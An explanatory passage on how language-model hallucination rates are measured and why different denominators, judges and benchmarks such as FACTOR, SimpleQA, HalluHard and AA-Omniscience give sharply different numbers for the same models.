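FACTOR scores mostly agreed with perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. But GPT-J 6B, which predicted Wikipedia slightly better than OPT-66B, was worse at telling true sentences from false ones. To find out which measure better reflects generated text, the researchers cut sentences off just before the altered detail and had both models continue them. People then judged whether each continuation got the fact right, got it wrong or didn't mention it. More than half didn't mention it, and the last row of the table covers the rest.

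| | GPT-J 6B | OPT-66B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| FACTOR accuracy on Wikipedia | 53.5% | 57.7% |
| True continuations | 24.8% | 38.8% |

Perplexity averages over every token, so a model can improve its perplexity by predicting style and grammar better without learning more facts. This comparison favors FACTOR, but it involves only two models.

A FACTOR score measures how often a model scores a true sentence above false alternatives, not how often it hallucinates. Even when OPT-66B scored the true sentence above the false one, only 46.6% of its own statements about the fact were true. For example, a model that gives the correct year a probability of 30% and seven other years 10% each passes the test, but under pure sampling it states a wrong year 70% of the time.

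FACTOR has one advantage over checking generated text because researchers choose which facts to test. A model that writes freely can stick to well-known facts, in which case its precision is little evidence of its accuracy on rarer ones.

### How the denominator can reverse a ranking

Suppose we ask two models the same 100 questions. Model A gets 90 right and 9 wrong, and abstains once. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains 40 times.

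| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right ÷ all questions | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 9% | 10% |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 9 ÷ 99 = 9.1% | 10 ÷ 60 = 16.7% |
| Wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |

Evaluators have published both the second and the fourth of these measures as "hallucination rates". Model A is slightly better on one and far worse on the other. Wrong answers as a share of all questions measure how often a user will be misled. Wrong answers as a share of wrong answers plus abstentions measure how often a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining when it fails to give the right answer, but this doesn't measure how often it fails.

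With only 100 questions, chance could explain some of these differences. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For a rate p measured on n questions, the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For wrong answers as a share of all questions, the intervals are 4.8% to 16.2% for model A and 5.5% to 17.4% for model B, so the test can't show which is better. Establishing a one-point difference at these rates would take about 6,600 questions per model, usually fewer if both models answer the same ones. For wrong answers as a share of wrong answers and abstentions combined, the intervals are 60% to 98% for model A and 11% to 33% for model B. That difference is real, even though model A's rate comes from only ten questions.

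Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Such leaderboards penalize abstention because a wrong guess costs nothing. If model B guessed on the 40 questions it had declined and got 10% of them right, its accuracy would rise from 50% to 54%, while its wrong answers would rise from 10 to 46. A scoring rule can remove this incentive by subtracting k points for each wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and an abstention none, a guess with probability p of being right pays off on average only when

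p > k ÷ (1 + k)

The threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 75% when k is 3.

A hallucination rate calculated as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions can't rank base models, because they rarely abstain unless the prompt encourages it. A model that never abstains scores 100%, whether it answers most questions correctly or almost none. A low score mainly reflects later training to abstain instead of guessing.

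### Whether larger base models hallucinate more

Studies of base models seem to disagree about the effect of size. The first row of the table comes from TruthfulQA, the second from Lee and colleagues, the third from FACTOR and the last from Ivgi and colleagues.

| What the study counts | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| True answers to questions about misconceptions | 37.0% (GPT-3, 350 million parameters) | 20.4% (GPT-3, 175 billion) |
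| Named entities missing from the relevant article | 63.7% (126 million) | 33.3% (530 billion) |
| True sentences preferred to three false versions | 46.6% (OPT, 2.7 billion) | 57.7% (OPT, 66 billion) |
| Inventions as a share of output about nonexistent subjects | About 15% (Pythia, under 1 billion) | Over 30% (Pythia, above 1 billion) |

These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of statements. A larger model learns more of its training text, including popular misconceptions and facts about real people. When the subject doesn't exist, a model has no facts to recall, and the larger models invented more because they repeated themselves less.

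The measured hallucination rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose a small model fills a 100-item list with 20 correct items, 15 inventions and 65 repetitions, and a larger model fills one with 40 correct items, 30 inventions and 30 repetitions. Inventions make up 15% of the small model's list and 30% of the larger model's, but 43% of the distinct items in both.

Longer outputs can also hide an improvement in accuracy when only the number of false claims is compared. In Spataru and colleagues' biographies, the share of false claims fell from 65% for Llama 2 7B to 55% for Llama 2 70B. But the larger model made more claims, so both wrote roughly 23 or 24 false ones per biography.

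On most ordinary factual text, each claim by a larger base model is less likely to be false, except on misconceptions and subjects the model knows nothing about. HALoGEN, a 2025 benchmark that includes some tasks a model should answer and others it should refuse, shows a similar division. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports HALoGEN's finding that larger models generally hallucinate less on the tasks they should answer, but not necessarily on those they should refuse.

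### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

Almost all recent hallucination rates were measured on models with extensive further training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) used prompts from FActScore's biography test and from LongFact, whose questions call for detailed answers about concepts or about objects such as people and places. For each answer, OpenAI's o3 model listed the claims relevant to the prompt, then searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

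OpenAI reports these error rates per claim for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, and for o3 itself, without and with web browsing:

| Test | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | o3, no browsing | gpt-5-thinking, browsing | o3, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 5.1% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 24.2% | 1.0% | 5.7% |

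Browsing reduced errors most on biographies, where OpenAI measured a drop of more than 18 percentage points in o3's error rate. GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on every test, but o3 was a weak baseline. According to a *Nature* article excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, the older GPT-4o had an error rate of 1.1% on LongFact objects without browsing, slightly lower than GPT-5's.

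OpenAI also tested the models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Gpt-5-thinking's share of claims with an error was 65% lower than o3's, and its share of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower. Both figures describe the same responses, so the size of the reported improvement depends on which measure is used. Human checkers agreed with the automated grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more errors than people did.

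### HalluLens and HalluHard

Models now do so well on well-documented subjects that newer benchmarks use obscure or nonexistent ones. HalluLens (2025) includes questions about invented entities, which a model should decline to answer. It defines hallucination as a conflict with the model's training data or with its input. Since outsiders rarely have the training data, HalluLens builds tasks from Wikipedia articles, which most developers presumably train on. Fan and colleagues object that a long answer may draw on some other document in the training data, so a conflict with Wikipedia doesn't prove a conflict with the training data.

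Their own benchmark, HalluHard, instead requires the model to cite a source for each factual claim. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each answer, another model writes a follow-up question, for a total of three turns. The judge looks up each cited source and reads its full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, and

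hallucination rate = hallucinated claims ÷ claims the judge could check

For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions, and the rate is the share of whole responses that contain at least one. The published average therefore combines rates per claim with rates per response. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Model | Average | Programming | Legal | Medical | Research |
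|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | 38.2 | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 30.2 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 |

Most errors were in what the models attributed to a source, not in the reference itself. On research questions, web search cut Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still went beyond what the source supported, as did 51.6% of the claims GPT-5.2-thinking made with web search. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found.

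Outside programming, rates rose in later turns, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared. In programming, rates fell, perhaps because the follow-up questions became narrower.

The judge checks five randomly chosen claims per response, which Fan and colleagues argue keeps the comparison fair when some models write more than others. This gives every response a similar weight, but a model that makes only a few safe claims still has an advantage. The judge also makes mistakes: in deciding whether the source supported the content of about 120 claims, it agreed with two human annotators' consensus 88% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

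In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models abstained more often when asked about artworks and papers that Fan and colleagues had invented than when asked about real but obscure ones. An obscure paper may have left traces in the training data, so a guess has some chance of being right. A model can therefore do well on HalluLens's invented entities and still guess about obscure real ones.

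### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis publishes some of the most up-to-date rates. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its test of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* defines the two main measures. The index runs from −100 to 100, and its description corresponds to

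index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

Abstaining costs nothing, so a guess pays off on average only if it is more likely right than wrong. The other measure is

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Except for its treatment of partly right answers, this is the measure that gave model A 90% and model B 20%. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard. It gave wrong answers to only about 1% of the questions it failed to get right, but this rate doesn't show how many it got right.

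When the test launched, only three models scored above zero on the index, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI's and xAI's models mainly to accuracy. By September 2026, the top score was 44.

Very different models can reach similar scores. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on September 30, compares Google's new model with GPT-6 Astra. The middle two rows below are calculated from the published rates and ignore partly right answers:

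| Measure | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right ÷ all questions | 50% | 63% |
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 7.5% | 19% |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 13% | 23% |
| Hallucination rate as published | 15% | 51% |
| Index | 42 | 43 |

GPT-6 Astra gives 13 more right answers and about 11 more wrong ones per 100 questions. The published hallucination rates differ by a factor of 3.4, while the error rates on attempted questions differ by a factor of 1.8.

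These scores come from an older version of the test. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 in October, after removing questions that were public or too easy, adding new ones and revising faulty ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new version has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once without tools. A model's score could differ between the versions just because the questions changed.

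Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy on version 1.1, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Voss (2026), in the news report *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that got at least 45% of the questions right. This figure comes from the news report rather than the evaluator's own page, and its wording, "at 4.2% on factual questions", is easy to misread. If the figure follows Artificial Analysis' definition, it is a percentage of the questions the model failed to get right. Those were at most 55% of the total, so the model gave wrong answers to at most 2.3% of all questions.

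### Why one model gets such different scores

GPT-5's reasoning version has results on several of these tests, all without web access:

| Test | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, objects | False claims in a detailed answer | 1.4% |
| FActScore | False claims in a biography | 3.7% |
| SimpleQA | Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 40% |
| SimpleQA | Wrong answers ÷ all questions not answered correctly | 89% |
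| HalluHard | Claims without support in the cited source, averaged with faulty programming responses | 64.8% |

The 89% is recalculated from OpenAI's figures of 55% right and 40% wrong. In LongFact and FActScore answers, the model chooses which facts to state and can leave out those it is unsure of. Each SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience question requires a particular fact, so the model has to know it, guess or abstain. HalluHard also requires the model to cite a source, and a true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. In the same *Nature* article, a researcher named Asai says that GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong without internet access, which fits the high HalluHard rate better than the low LongFact one.

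Scores from model developers' own tests can be hard to compare even within one company. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because its graders, data and policies change. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the card gave almost no details of OpenAI's internal hallucination test. It omitted even the number of test items, which readers need to calculate a confidence interval.

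None of these rates is directly comparable with figures from the time of GPT-3. The closest comparison is on FActScore, where text-davinci-003 had an error rate of 57.5% in 2023 and gpt-5-thinking had 3.7% in 2025. The two evaluations used different methods, though much of the improvement is surely real. Min and colleagues' human checkers used only Wikipedia and counted irrelevant claims as errors, while the 2025 evaluation used o3 as the checker, with web search, and checked only relevant claims. Text-davinci-003 was also instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't include the GPT-3 base model.

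A base model would also struggle with the format of the newer tests. HalluHard requires citations and a three-turn conversation, and without suitable examples in the prompt, a base model might write the user's next question itself. Researchers could instead apply a current judge to text that people saved from GPT-3. Old and new outputs would then have the same source and judge, but the prompts, lengths and sampling rules would still be whatever GPT-3's users chose.
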